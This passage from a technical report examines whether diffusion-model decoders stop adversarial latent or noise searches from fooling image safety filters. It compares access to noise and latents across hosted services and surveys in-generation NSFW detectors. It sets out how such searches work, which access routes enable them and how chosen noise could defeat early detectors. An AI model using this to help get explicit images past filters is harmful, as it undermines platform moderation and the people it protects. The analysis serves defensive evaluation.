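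Decoders also respond more strongly to some latent directions than to others. *RB-LDC* (Jeong, Jeon and Kim, 2026) studied the VA-VAE autoencoder, whose latents have 32 channels. It divided each latent into blocks of 128 values and averaged $J^{\top}J$ over many images to measure how strongly the picture responds to each direction within a block. The largest squared response was 408 times the smallest, so a latent change in the most sensitive direction alters the picture about 20 times as much as an equal change in the least sensitive one.

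They tested this on 256 images, using a diffusion model's imperfect guesses at the clean latents. They removed the same small amount of error from each guess in two ways, once along the 16 most sensitive directions of every block and once along the 16 least sensitive. Halfway through generation, each correction removed 2.7% of the squared latent error. The error in the decoded picture fell by 19.0% when they corrected the most sensitive directions and by 0.3% when they corrected the least sensitive.

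VA-VAE was more uneven than Stable Diffusion's four-channel autoencoder. Changing some of its latent values barely affects the picture, so counting them may exaggerate how much freedom a wide latent gives.

The directions that change the picture most may differ from those that change a classifier's score most. Jeong and colleagues found a substantially different set of sensitive directions when they measured differences with the internal features of an image-recognition network instead of pixel values. A safety filter would have its own set, which depends on $g$ as well as $J$.

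### Fine detail that the decoder adds itself

Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, report something that seems to contradict the finding about fine detail. They studied how diffusion models memorise training images, and for this they needed to know how much the decoder stretches the latent space around each image. The squared length of a small pixel change is

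$$\lVert J\delta\rVert^2=\delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\delta,$$

and the matrix $J^{\top}J$ in the middle is called the pullback metric. They define the decoder's distortion at a latent as

$$\sqrt{\det(J^{\top}J)}=\prod_i\sigma_i,$$

the factor by which the decoder expands a tiny volume. Computing thousands of singular values for every image would take too long, so they estimated the 20 largest and added their logarithms.

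The directions with the largest singular values appeared to change fine spatial detail in the picture. If so, fine detail can be among the things the decoder passes most strongly.

Both findings can be true because they come from different comparisons. Lin and colleagues compared a decoder with no decoder, while Rao and colleagues compared a decoder's directions with each other and looked at the few strongest. In a picture of a dog, a small latent change might rearrange the fur, altering thousands of pixel values in fine detail. The decoder still might not be able to add every faint pattern that would follow a classifier's gradient. Fine detail affects the score only to the extent that it overlaps with $g$.

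The amount of distortion also depended on the images. It varied widely across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures but was nearly uniform for CelebA, a set of aligned photographs of faces. Pictures with more fine detail tended to have higher distortion on ImageNet (correlation 0.64) and CIFAR-10 (0.72), but the correlation for CelebA was −0.29. A single figure for how much a decoder suppresses would therefore be misleading, since the same latent change can change one picture much more than another.

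Newer models seem to behave similarly. In *Geometric Decoupling*, Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) compared local stretching in Stable Diffusion 3.5 with how much the picture's fine detail changed along the most sensitive direction they sampled. The rank correlation was 0.84 for ordinary prompts and 0.82 for prompts such as a melting chair. Part of this agreement is built in, because both measures grow whenever the picture responds more strongly overall.

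Liang and colleagues also give a reason not to trust the linear approximation very far. They moved from one initial noise array to another in small, even steps and recorded how far the final latent moved at each step. With ordinary prompts, the largest movement on a path was about twice the average. The average movement was about 17% larger with the strange prompts than with ordinary ones. These jumps arise during denoising, so they affect a search over initial noise more than a search over final latents.

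### Does a bottleneck protect a classifier?

Researchers once hoped to use this kind of suppression as a defence. In 2018, Samangouei and colleagues proposed Defense-GAN, which used a GAN trained on the same sort of pictures as the classifier. It searched for the closest match to an image that the GAN could produce, and passed that match to the classifier in place of the original. If an attacker had added a faint pattern that the GAN couldn't produce, the pattern would disappear.

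Defense-GAN's developers claimed 96% accuracy on attacked images of handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 55% the same year by approximating the gradient through the replacement step. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reduced it to 3% under the same limit on pixel changes. Accuracy was 5% with the settings Defense-GAN's developers had recommended.

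They succeeded by searching among pictures that the GAN could produce. The replacement step leaves such a picture almost unchanged, since the most similar picture the GAN can produce is the picture itself. Defense-GAN could therefore remove the classifier's errors on pictures outside the GAN's range, but not its errors on pictures within that range.

When someone searches a latent diffusion model's latents or initial noise, every image they test has already passed through the model's decoder, so any pattern that fools the filter has survived the decoder's suppression.

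The bottleneck may even help the search. Jalal and colleagues argue that a short code is easier to optimise than all the pixels. Searching over codes also allows a free search for new pictures, whereas most arrays of pixel values are meaningless. Stable Diffusion's decoder rules out many pictures that might have fooled the classifier, along with an enormous number of useless ones.

Jalal and colleagues then used the search to improve a classifier. Suppose a real image and a slightly altered copy are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, and each lies within $\eta$ of some picture that the generator can produce. By the triangle inequality, those two generated pictures are at most

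$$\eta+\varepsilon+\eta=2\eta+\varepsilon$$

apart. So if a classifier treats every pair of generated pictures that close together alike, no alteration of size $\varepsilon$ can change its answer after both images have gone through the replacement step. They searched for pairs that the classifier treated differently and trained it on them, alternating with ordinary training on altered images. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack rose from 91.88%, the best earlier result, to 96.26%.

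This works only if the generator can closely reproduce real images. A poor generator makes $\eta$ large, and the classifier must then assign the same label to images that may differ. Digits are far easier to reproduce than photographs, so the result may not hold for a filter for explicit images.

Morlock and Wang (2020) found the same gap between the two kinds of attack in a follow-up, *MAD-VAE*. They reproduced Defense-VAE, a faster relative of Defense-GAN that cleans images with an autoencoder. Its accuracy was between 96% and 98% under six attacks that altered pixels, but 44% under the latent search of Jalal and colleagues. These figures aren't directly comparable because the attacks limit changes differently.

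Morlock and Wang also tried three improved versions of the defence. All three did better against the pixel attacks, at 98% to 99%, but slightly worse against the latent search, at 39% to 43%. Good results against altered pixels therefore did not show how well a defence would handle chosen latents.

They also warn that latent attacks may have a significant flaw. The search tended to pull a digit's code towards the codes of other digits, and the decoded picture looked more like those digits. If a 4 turns into a 9, a classifier that labels it "9" is correct, but the result still counts as a successful attack in the test.

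### Searches through Stable Diffusion's decoder

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to modern image generators than the work on digits and small GANs. They used the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5 to encode 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each one, they searched for a change to the latent that made an object classifier, ResNet-50, mislabel the decoded picture. The search used no other classifier's weights. They then tested the pictures on eight other classifiers, four of which were convolutional networks like ResNet-50 and four transformers, which process images quite differently.

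Merely encoding and decoding a photograph could change the answer, so they measured that separately:

| Treatment of the photographs | Classifiers fooled | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded and decoded only | 10.2% | 26.0 |
| Latent optimised | 96.8% | 19.9 |
| Latent optimised, default form | 89.9% | 22.3 |

PSNR measures how close a picture is to the original photograph. It is defined as

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared pixel error}},$$

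so higher is closer, and a fall of 3 means that the squared error has roughly doubled. A PSNR of 26.0 corresponds to a typical error of about 13 brightness levels out of 255, and 19.9 to about 26 levels. The default form limits the visible damage and fools the classifiers somewhat less often.

The decoder's suppression didn't protect the classifiers. The percentages include ResNet-50, whose weights the search used, but leaving it out makes little difference. On average, the other eight classifiers mislabelled 88.7% of the pictures from the default form and at least 96.4% of those from plain optimisation. The most resistant classifier, a transformer called ViT-B/16, mislabelled 71% of the pictures from the default form.

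The search did have to make large changes. Shaar and colleagues asked eight people to look at single pictures and judge whether each was original or modified, using 50 pictures of each kind. They included pictures from several other methods, some of which edit pixels directly:

| Method | Classifiers fooled | PSNR | Judged original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean photographs) | not applicable | not applicable | 91.5% |
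| Latent Transfer Attack, default form | 89.9% | 22.3 | 19.0% |
| P2FA (edits pixels) | 83.4% | 26.9 | 11.5% |
| GI-FGSM (edits pixels) | 52.2% | 25.9 | 19.2% |
| DiffAttack (uses a diffusion model) | 51.1% | 23.3 | 57.0% |

The latent search's pictures had almost three times as much squared error as P2FA's, yet viewers accepted them as original slightly more often. The two methods also scored about the same on LPIPS, the automatic measure of visible difference. With only eight viewers, small differences in the last column mean little. DiffAttack's pictures were much harder to spot but fooled far fewer classifiers.

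These results fit the two-direction example, in which the shortest latent change was larger in pixels than the best direct edit and almost entirely coarse. In an analysis of 100 images, the latent search's changes were also more concentrated in coarse structure than those of any other method tested. The decoder may not be the only cause, because the default form also includes measures against fine-grained artefacts.

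Coarse changes may also explain why the pictures fooled classifiers that the search had never used. Faint, fine patterns often depend on quirks of one network, whereas different networks have to respond to much of the same coarse structure. Shaar and colleagues favour this explanation. The coarse changes also survived purification, a defence that tries to clean the images, better than the changes made by other methods.

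According to the paper, the decoder probably excludes some effective changes, particularly those that need fine control of individual pixels. The remaining changes were enough in this test.

### How far this applies to safety filters

The results show that a picture compressed to 48 times fewer numbers can still fool a classifier after decoding, so compression alone doesn't make the decoder a safeguard. The formula $g^{\top}J\delta$ applies to a safety filter's score as well as to a lemon score. But it doesn't show how large a change would be needed to fool a filter, and none of these studies tested one.

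Visible changes would matter less in a test of a safety filter. Shaar and colleagues asked viewers whether a photograph looked modified, whereas a provider's judges would ask whether a picture is prohibited, and an explicit picture with odd colours or smeared textures still is. Many of the 81% of pictures that viewers recognised as modified could therefore count as misses in the corresponding test of a filter. PSNR also has no direct equivalent for a generated picture, because there is no original to compare it with.

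The success rates may also overstate the danger. The viewers didn't name the objects they saw, so some of the pictures may no longer have clearly shown the original object. A search for explicit images would face the same problem, perhaps more severely if the filter responds to the coarse shapes that make a picture explicit, because the changes that lower the score most could also remove the explicit content. A filter that relies on background, colour or style would be easier to mislead without removing that content. Only a test with human judges could establish which case is more common.

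The decoder's suppression of fine detail may do little to help a filter that shrinks pictures before scoring them, because the shrinking would remove that detail anyway. Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Reducing a 512-by-512 picture to that size, with proper smoothing, removes patterns that repeat more often than about every 4.6 pixels. That includes the patterns Lin and colleagues measured, which repeat every two to four pixels.

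Shaar and colleagues' search edited the latents of real photographs directly. Someone who can choose only the initial noise is more restricted, because a change to the noise has to pass through the denoising steps before it reaches the decoder. The flow-matching results of Fukumizu and colleagues suggest that denoising shrinks changes that lead away from realistic pictures, so some latents that fool a filter may not be reachable from any ordinary noise array.

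The success against unfamiliar classifiers is also limited evidence that a picture that fools one safety filter will fool another. All nine classifiers in the test sort pictures into the same ImageNet classes, whereas safety filters follow different policies and learn from different collections of images.

The most obvious gap is that the test used Stable Diffusion's four-channel autoencoder, not the wider ones in FLUX. More channels should let more fine detail through, since developers add them partly to reproduce images more faithfully. A search might then succeed with smaller and less visible changes. The unevenness of VA-VAE suggests that the gain could be smaller than the number of channels implies. But VA-VAE is a different autoencoder, and Jeong and colleagues didn't try to fool a classifier with it.

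Pixel diffusion has no decoder, so $J$ is the identity matrix and someone who can edit the final array can change it in any pixel direction. Someone who controls only the noise still has to work through the denoising network, which can suppress fine detail on its own. Before extra training, Lin and colleagues' pixel models produced less fine detail than real photographs contain. The training brought DeCo close to the photographs' level. Improving image quality could therefore also remove some of the suppression that made faint patterns hard to produce, though Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

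## Who can choose the noise or the latent

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can choose the initial noise and edit every later latent, but they can usually switch off the local safety filter too. OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs run filters on their own servers, where users can't remove them. These companies document prompts, pictures and sometimes a seed as inputs, but not noise arrays or latents. A latent search would be most useful where a user can supply noise or latents but can't remove the filter, which seems to be rare.

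### Six kinds of access

A person who can edit the noise or latent can change it in small steps, using gradients to choose the direction and the filter's score to check whether each step helped. A person who can avoid the filter altogether has no reason to search for its mistakes.

| Kind of access | Edit the noise or latent? | Obtain gradients? | See the filter's score? | Avoid the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
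| Open model on the user's own machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a local filter | Usually |
| Hosted service, prompt only | No | No | Usually not | No |
| Hosted service, prompt and seed | No | No | Usually not | Usually not |
| Hosted service, starting image | Indirectly | No | Usually not | Usually not |
| Hosted workflow that takes latents | Yes | If the host runs the customer's code | Depends on the host | Depends on the host |
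| Service that only decodes latents | Final latent only | Only with a copy of the decoder | Depends on the service | If the user has the decoder |

Avoiding the filter means getting the image without the filter scoring it. The gradient column refers to the generator and decoder. Computing gradients of the filter's score also requires the filter's weights. Anyone can download these for an open detector such as NudeNet, but not for a filter on someone else's server.

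### What the large services accept

OpenAI's developer reference page *Create image* lists the settings for GPT Image models. Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [pro]* does the same for a hosted model, and Google Cloud's *Generate deterministic images* gives the common settings for Imagen.

| | GPT Image | FLUX.2 [pro] | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation as of | November 2026 | June 2026 | May 2026 |
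| Seed | None | An integer | 1 to 2,147,483,647 |
| Noise array or latent | None | None | None listed |
| Filter strictness | Two levels | Six levels | Three levels |
| Filter's scores | None | None listed | Rounded, on request |

Customers of all three services can make the filter less strict, but none of the listed levels turns it off.

OpenAI's users can't set a seed, so they can't request the same noise twice. If the GPT Image models don't use diffusion, there may be no noise array to choose. The service can send up to three partial images before the final one, but these are pictures, not latents. Many people reach an image model through a third-party app. OpenAI lets the app's developer attach an identifier for each user, which OpenAI uses to detect abuse. The developer also decides which settings to pass on, so the public may get only a prompt box even when the underlying service accepts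 a seed.

Black Forest Labs also publishes open models, including FLUX.2 klein, and anyone who runs one can supply any initial noise. Whether a user can choose the noise therefore depends more on the product than on the company.

Other companies also offer FLUX.2 [pro]. An example in Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [pro] Preview* uses a seed to make an image reproducible. Runware returns up to 20 results per request, each from a different seed, and lets customers decide whether to run content checking, though Black Forest Labs' own moderation may still apply.

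Imagen always produces the same pictures from the same seed and inputs if the customer turns off the hidden watermark that Google adds by default. Google is retiring Imagen, though. *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, a guide from Google's app development platform Firebase, gives 17 August 2026 as the earliest shutdown date. In *Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 publisher models return 404*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that a new project couldn't reach any Imagen model while Gemini's image generation worked, but one report doesn't show that Imagen has closed for everyone.

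According to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the replacement Gemini models take text and pictures, and users can revise a picture over several turns. The models return one picture at a time and always add the watermark. Firebase matches Imagen's settings with their Gemini equivalents but doesn't cover seeds, so it doesn't show whether the new models accept one.

### What users learn from a refusal

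Users of hosted services usually learn that a filter blocked something, but not how close the image came to passing. Microsoft's documentation for image generation on Azure gives an example of a blocked image, with an error code and a one-line message. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes requesting six images and receiving none, with only a general statement that the safety system had rejected the request. The developer also reports that other requests can return fewer images than asked for, without explanation.

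Imagen gave its customers more information, including a code showing whether a blocked picture fell under sexual content, violence or another category. It could also return rounded scores for categories such as pornography, but these are not necessarily the scores its filter uses to decide whether to block a picture. Google Cloud distinguishes the "safety attributes" it reports from the "safety filters" it applies, and the two lists don't fully match. For example, it reports a score for health content but doesn't block pictures because of it.

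### Why a seed doesn't allow small steps

A seed lets a user repeat a noise array but not adjust it, since any other seed gives an unrelated array. Almost certainly no seed would produce a slightly changed version, so the user couldn't measure the effect of a small change to the noise even if a service returned an exact score for every picture.

A prompt-only service draws new noise for each request, so its users can also keep trying without choosing a seed. The provider could see a long run of blocked pictures from the same account before one got through.

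The main benefit of a seed is letting a user keep the noise the same while changing something else. Someone who likes a picture of lemons on a blue table can reuse the seed, ask for a green table and perhaps keep most of the composition. Reusing the seed also makes it easier to see what a change of wording does.

### Starting from an uploaded picture

An uploaded picture can give finer control over the latent than a seed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, shows the usual process in its *Getting Started* guide to encoding, using a sketch of mountains and a prompt for a fantasy landscape. An encoder turns the sketch into a latent. The software then adds noise and starts denoising partway through, so the result keeps some of the sketch.

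Write $x_0$ for the uploaded picture, $E$ for the encoder and $\epsilon$ for the added noise. In the earlier notation, denoising starts from

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,E(x_0)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The user chooses the encoded picture $x_0$, and the service normally draws the noise $\epsilon$. If $\alpha_t=0.25$, raising one value of $x_0$ by 0.02 raises the same entry of the starting array by 0.01. The user can therefore, in principle, change the starting array in small steps, which isn't possible with a seed alone.

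In practice the control is indirect. The user can make only changes that the encoder passes on, and an ordinary image file stores brightness as whole numbers, so very small adjustments are lost in rounding. If the service draws new noise for every run, the effect of a small change is also hard to separate from chance. The service doesn't return gradients, so the user would have to find useful changes by trial and error.

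Some services that accept pictures don't use them as a starting point. FLUX.2 [pro] takes up to eight, but Black Forest Labs doesn't specify whether any of them becomes the starting latent or they all guide generation as the prompt does. If they all guide generation, the user can't directly influence the array that denoising starts from.

Providers have a simpler reason to worry about uploads, since a picture can contain prohibited content that an innocent prompt doesn't mention. Google Cloud therefore checks uploaded pictures as well as generated ones, and Black Forest Labs applies its strictness setting to both. Runware offers an optional check of the prompt and any input pictures before generation starts. These checks screen the content of the upload, so they may not catch a harmless-looking picture that someone has adjusted for its effect on the latent.

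### Why search if the filter can be switched off?

The main argument against taking latent searches seriously is that the people best able to run them don't need to. Anyone who edits the noise of an open model is running the model on a computer they control, so they also control the filter. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, for example, is optional. Without a filter, an ordinary prompt produces whatever explicit images the model can make, while a search takes longer, needs more memory and may distort the result.

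For someone who only wants to have the picture, I think the argument is nearly decisive.

It is weaker where the user can't change the software. A phone app might package an open model with a filter that the user can't remove, or a university might run a model on a shared server that students can use but not modify. But these users can seldom edit the noise either.

The argument also assumes that the local filter is the only one. If the person wants to post the picture on a website that screens uploads, switching off the local filter doesn't affect the website's filter, which runs on the website's servers. The website's operator has good reason to hide the filter's weights and scores, as image services generally do.

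Without the weights of the website's filter, the person can't compute the gradient of its score, even if they have all the generator's weights. They would have to work with a different filter and hope that the website's filter makes the same mistakes. Shaar and colleagues' success against unfamiliar object classifiers is only limited evidence that it would. If the person tested guesses on the website itself, they would learn only whether each one passed, and they could lose their account after repeated rejections.

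A website that accepts uploads accepts pictures from any source, so the person could edit the pixels of a finished picture instead of its latent. In Shaar and colleagues' object test, the default latent search fooled the classifiers only somewhat more often than P2FA, which edits pixels. If safety filters behaved similarly, access to latents would give a person trying to publish only a small advantage.

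### Hugging Face's remote decoding

Hugging Face's *Hybrid Inference* (2025) describes a free, experimental service that receives latents directly from users. The service opened on 2 March 2025 for people using Diffusers, the company's library for running diffusion models, and a matching service for encoding pictures followed on 10 March.

The user's own machine does the denoising. It loads the generator without a decoder, produces a final latent and sends it to Hugging Face, whose server returns the picture. The purpose is to save graphics memory. Hugging Face's *Getting Started* guide to decoding gives these figures for local decoding on an RTX 3070, an older consumer graphics card:

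| Decoder | Picture size | Time | Share of the card's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 512 × 512 | 0.10 s | 16% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 1024 × 1024 | 0.42 s | 56% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, in tiles | 1024 × 1024 | 0.75 s | 16% |
| SDXL | 512 × 512 | 0.18 s | 32% |
| SDXL | 1024 × 1024 | 0.79 s | 96% |

Decoding a large SDXL picture uses nearly all of the graphics card's memory, leaving no room for the rest of the model. Decoding it in tiles, one part at a time, can save memory but takes longer and reduces quality. The guide also covers remote decoding for FLUX.1 and the video model HunyuanVideo.

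The guide's first example sends an array of random numbers that no generator has processed, so the service didn't require the latent to come from a normal denoising run. An edited latent would have the same format as any other.

Hugging Face's *Hybrid Inference API Reference* lists what a request can contain: the latent array, its scaling, the picture's dimensions and the output format. It lists no field for a prompt, so a filter on the server could examine only the latent and the decoded picture. The service returns an image, a video or an array of pixel values. The reference documents no moderation setting, safety flag or score, and the guides don't mention moderation. The server may still have had a filter, since a company can run one without documenting it.

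It is unclear whether the service still runs. A copy of Hugging Face's library still contained the function for sending latents in May 2026, and Hugging Face's *Remote VAE Inference Endpoints* still offered the models and server code in June. But published code often stays available after the servers it calls have shut down.

Even a working remote decoding service without a filter would let its users do almost nothing new. They already have the generator, and Hugging Face names the public model behind each remote decoder, so anyone can download the same decoder, run it locally and compute its gradients, which the remote service doesn't return. Remote decoding mainly helps people with too little graphics memory.

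A decoding service would matter more if its decoder were secret. Users could then choose latents but would need the service to turn them into pictures, and a filter on the server would check every picture.

### Renting a machine for the whole workflow

Other companies rent out machines that run ComfyUI, a program for building an image generator out of connected modules called nodes. One node might denoise a latent and pass it to another for decoding. A customer who can install their own nodes can change the latent before it reaches the decoder.

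RunComfy's *HFRemoteVAE(Decode Only)* advertises private ComfyUI workspaces where customers can upload models and nodes, and describes a node that sends latents to Hugging Face for decoding. ComfyDeploy's *Nodes Browser* explains how to add a similar node to a rented machine. That node excludes Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL because their decoders usually run faster on local hardware, which is further evidence that remote decoding is a convenience.

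A rented machine of this kind gives the customer much the same access as their own computer. They can remove any filter they added to the workflow. If the host checks every finished picture with a filter outside the customer's control, the customer could still edit latents, and perhaps compute gradients through the generator, but the result would have to pass the host's filter.

### How much the latent access adds

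Prompt-only and seed-only services don't belong in a ranking of latent access, because their users can't edit the noise or the latent. The other cases differ mainly in whether the user has an easier alternative:

| Rank | Case | What the user could do anyway | What choosing latents adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Host accepts latents and enforces its own filter | Change the prompt and draw again | Small steps, and gradients if the generator is open |
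| 2 | Own machine, with a separate filter on a publishing platform | Edit the finished picture's pixels | Possibly a somewhat better chance of passing |
| 3 | Hosted service that takes a starting image | Change the prompt or the picture's visible content | A little indirect control |
| 4 | Decoding service with a public decoder | Decode the latent at home | Almost nothing |
| 5 | Own machine, with only a local filter | Switch the filter off | Nothing |

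The order of the second and third cases is uncertain. A service that kept the noise fixed and used the uploaded picture as its starting latent would give users more control than one that treated the picture as loose guidance. The usefulness of a latent search against a publishing platform depends on how often different safety filters make the same mistakes.

The first case also depends on the host keeping control of the latents. If customers can download them and the decoder is public, they can produce the picture elsewhere without it passing through the host's filter. The latent search then adds no more than it does on the customer's own machine. It adds most when the decoder is private and every picture must pass through the host's filter, but none of these companies documents such an arrangement.

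## What providers can do about chosen noise and latents

A company that runs its own image generator can prevent users from searching over noise or latents by sampling the noise itself and accepting no arrays from them. The large hosted services already appear to work this way. A provider that can't do this has to rely on detectors that run during generation or on stronger checks of the finished image. Researchers have tested several such detectors on misleading prompts, but not on chosen noise.

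### Removing what a search needs

A search has to change the noise or latents in small steps and observe the effect of each step. If the provider draws new noise for every request, a user can't make those small changes and can only keep sampling at random.

The provider can still accept seeds, since users can't make small changes to the noise by changing the seed. Refusing seeds, as OpenAI's service does, makes results hard to reproduce and stops users from keeping the same noise while they change the prompt. It adds little safety, since users can generate again with new random noise anyway.

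Refusing latents takes more away from legitimate users. People with little graphics memory could no longer decode latents remotely, and artists could no longer blend two latents or resume a half-finished picture. Users also couldn't run methods such as ReNO and InitNO, which improve pictures by editing the noise, but a provider could run these methods on its own servers, choose the target score itself and return only the picture.

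Uploaded starting images need separate treatment because they give users some indirect control over the starting latent. Drawing fresh noise for each run makes it harder for users to see the effect of a small change to the upload, but it also means that an artist who slightly corrects a sketch gets a noticeably different picture each time.

Hiding the filter's scores makes each attempt less informative. If a fraction $p$ of a user's prohibited images pass, a yes-or-no verdict carries on average

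$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. For $p=1\%$ this is 0.08 bits, whereas a score rounded to one decimal place can carry up to 3.5. Developers lose a way to set their own thresholds and to find out why the service blocked a harmless picture. Giving the category of the violation without a score would help them and reveal less.

Limiting repeated attempts helps even when users draw noise at random instead of searching for it. If a filter misses 1% of prohibited images and the service suspends an account after five blocked images, a user making independent draws has a 4.9% chance of a miss before the suspension, compared with 63% over 100 draws. A person with several accounts gets more attempts, so the provider also has to recognise linked accounts.

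Honest customers can reach the same limit. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures, about 0.3% of customers who make 100 of them get at least five false alarms, but at 5%, more than half do. Limiting the rate of blocked images, with a way to appeal, would treat frequent users more fairly than a limit on the total number.

### Why a length check can't prove that noise is random

A provider that wants to accept noise arrays might try to check that each one was drawn at random. For Stable Diffusion v1, checking that the array's Euclidean norm is close to 128 is not enough. An array in which every entry is 1 has a norm of exactly 128 but is not random. The test constrains only one degree of freedom and leaves the user free to choose the other 16,383.

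More thorough tests, such as the probability regulariser in Direct Noise Optimization, would reject the array of ones. But they measure whether an array looks typical, and a chosen array can. If someone draws a million arrays at home and submits a favourite, that array did come from a random number generator, and a general test cannot detect the 999,999 they discarded. An edited array can look typical too, since by the isoperimetric inequality a miss often lies within a few units of a random array.

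The provider can be sure of an array's origin only if it drew the array itself. It could attach a digital signature to each array it issues, so that users can save the array and resubmit it later. Any edit would invalidate the signature. Users could therefore reproduce their images but couldn't search by making small changes to an array, though using a seed is a simpler way to achieve both.

### Detectors that work during generation

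In-generation detection classifies the content before the picture is finished, so the provider can stop a prohibited request early and save computing time. The systems differ mainly in which intermediate values they use.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, introduced In-Generation Detection (IGD), which passes the noise that Stable Diffusion predicts at step 5 of 50 to a small five-layer network that labels the request safe or unsafe. They trained the network on 1,400 ordinary captions and 1,400 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts associated with unsafe images. IGD averaged 92.45% accuracy over two test sets, one of plainly unsafe prompts and one that included prompts disguised by five published attack methods. When set to catch 95% of the unsafe prompts, it also flagged 16.78% of the harmless ones.

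A stopped request skips 45 of the 50 steps. Yang, Huang and colleagues call the added delay negligible but don't report how long it is. Accuracy on plainly unsafe prompts was about 90% for each of Stable Diffusion v1.4, v1.5 and v2.1, which are closely related models.

Chosen noise could be a particular problem for IGD. Early in denoising, the predicted noise closely resembles the initial noise, so anyone who chooses the initial noise also largely determines IGD's input.

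*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) describes a detector that uses features from inside the denoising network at step 10. The detector reuses the network's trained cross-attention weights but replaces the prompt with seven fixed concepts, including "sexual" and "violence". A small trained network then estimates the probability of each type of content.

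In one of their examples, they gave the generator a prompt for a bloody image during the first step only, then switched to a prompt about a dog on grass. The final picture still contained blood, which shows why such an early check can work.

Liu and colleagues generated ten images with different seeds for each of 7,640 prompts and used AI models to label the images, with people checking about 10%. They found that 54% of the images were unsafe but 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, so whether a picture was acceptable often depended on the noise alone. When they labelled images generated from I2P prompts in the same way, only 32% were unsafe. IGD's test counts every I2P prompt as unsafe, so its accuracy measures how well it recognises risky prompts more than how well it recognises explicit pictures. This matters because someone using chosen noise could write an innocent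 prompt.

Wukong was 94.5% accurate on test prompts from its own dataset, 92.3% on the CoPro dataset and 85.8% on I2P. The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate. On disguised prompts, Wukong scored a random unsafe image above a random safe one between 83% and 92% of the time, compared with 95% on its own dataset.

Wukong takes about 1.9 seconds to stop a request, while Liu and colleagues put a full run followed by an image filter at over 10 seconds. It adds only 0.12 seconds to a harmless request. Liu and colleagues describe Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but they didn't run the two on the same test. Results were similar on Stable Diffusion v1.5, v2.1 and SDXL. Wukong needs the U-Net design that these models share, so it doesn't work on FLUX without changes.

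FlowGuard, described by Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, is meant to work across generators. It replaces each model's decoder with a linear approximation,

$$\hat x = Wz+b,$$

which turns an intermediate latent $z$ into a rough 128-by-128-pixel sketch. As few as 100 pairs of latents and images are enough to fit $W$ and $b$. FlowGuard then blurs the sketch to suppress noise and gives it to an image classifier that all the generators share. The developers trained this classifier on nearly finished images first and gradually added noisier ones.

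FlowGuard's F1 score on human-labelled test images at step 20 of 50 was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the five generators used in training, and between 0.74 and 0.88 for four others. It missed about a third of the unsafe images from two of those four, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adapting it to a new generator takes only a new linear map, but the provider would still need to test the result. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate.

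Yang, Fan and colleagues report that the linear map cut decoding time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds. Those times probably overstate the saving for one picture, since Hugging Face measured 0.10 seconds for a full Stable Diffusion v1.5 decode on an older consumer card.

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, combines three measures. A classifier grades the encoded prompt, a second component alters risky prompts so that they produce acceptable images, and a detector checks the latent about halfway through denoising. The detector uses $\hat z_0$, the sampler's estimate of the clean latent, because the current latent is still too noisy.

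InGuard was tested on 10,000 prompts covering pornography, gore and protected cartoon characters, along with harmless requests. Without any safeguard, 43% to 56% of the pictures from five generators were unsafe. With InGuard, 1.2% to 2.1% were unsafe. A conventional prompt check and image filter did about as well, leaving 1.2% to 3.0%. InGuard blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the conventional system. The two systems used different thresholds, which may explain part of that gap.

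Only the latent detector would be likely to help against an innocent prompt with chosen noise, and these system-wide figures don't show how much it contributed. In a separate test, its average F1 was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of a detector that checks finished images. When the latent detector stops a request, it saves 50% to 56% of the denoising steps, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure the time saved. Each generator needs its own trained detector.

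Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, take advantage of a calculation that many generators already do. In classifier-free guidance, the network runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. Their system, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), compares activations inside the network between the two runs:

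$$D_t=H_t^{p}-H_t^{\varnothing}.$$

CSTI summarises these differences at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and gives the summaries to a linear classifier. To set the threshold, Li and colleagues ran it on 200 harmless prompts. CSTI stops a request if no more than 14 of those prompts scored at least as high as the request. This controls false alarms only if future harmless requests resemble those 200.

They also reran IGD and Wukong, adapting them where a generator's design required it. With each detector set to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, these are the shares of unsafe prompts they caught:

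| Generator | IGD | Wukong | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 90.8% | 84.2% | 94.9% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 87.1% | 86.9% | 94.8% |
| SDXL | 83.8% | 80.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 75.9% | 77.6% | 92.4% |
| Z-Image | 79.8% | 76.2% | 95.8% |

CSTI's developers ran this comparison, and a rival's method may perform below its best when adapted to a new generator. The older detectors' lower results on the last two models still suggest that a detector that is accurate on early versions of Stable Diffusion won't necessarily be as accurate on other generators. CSTI also has to be trained separately for each generator and each type of content.

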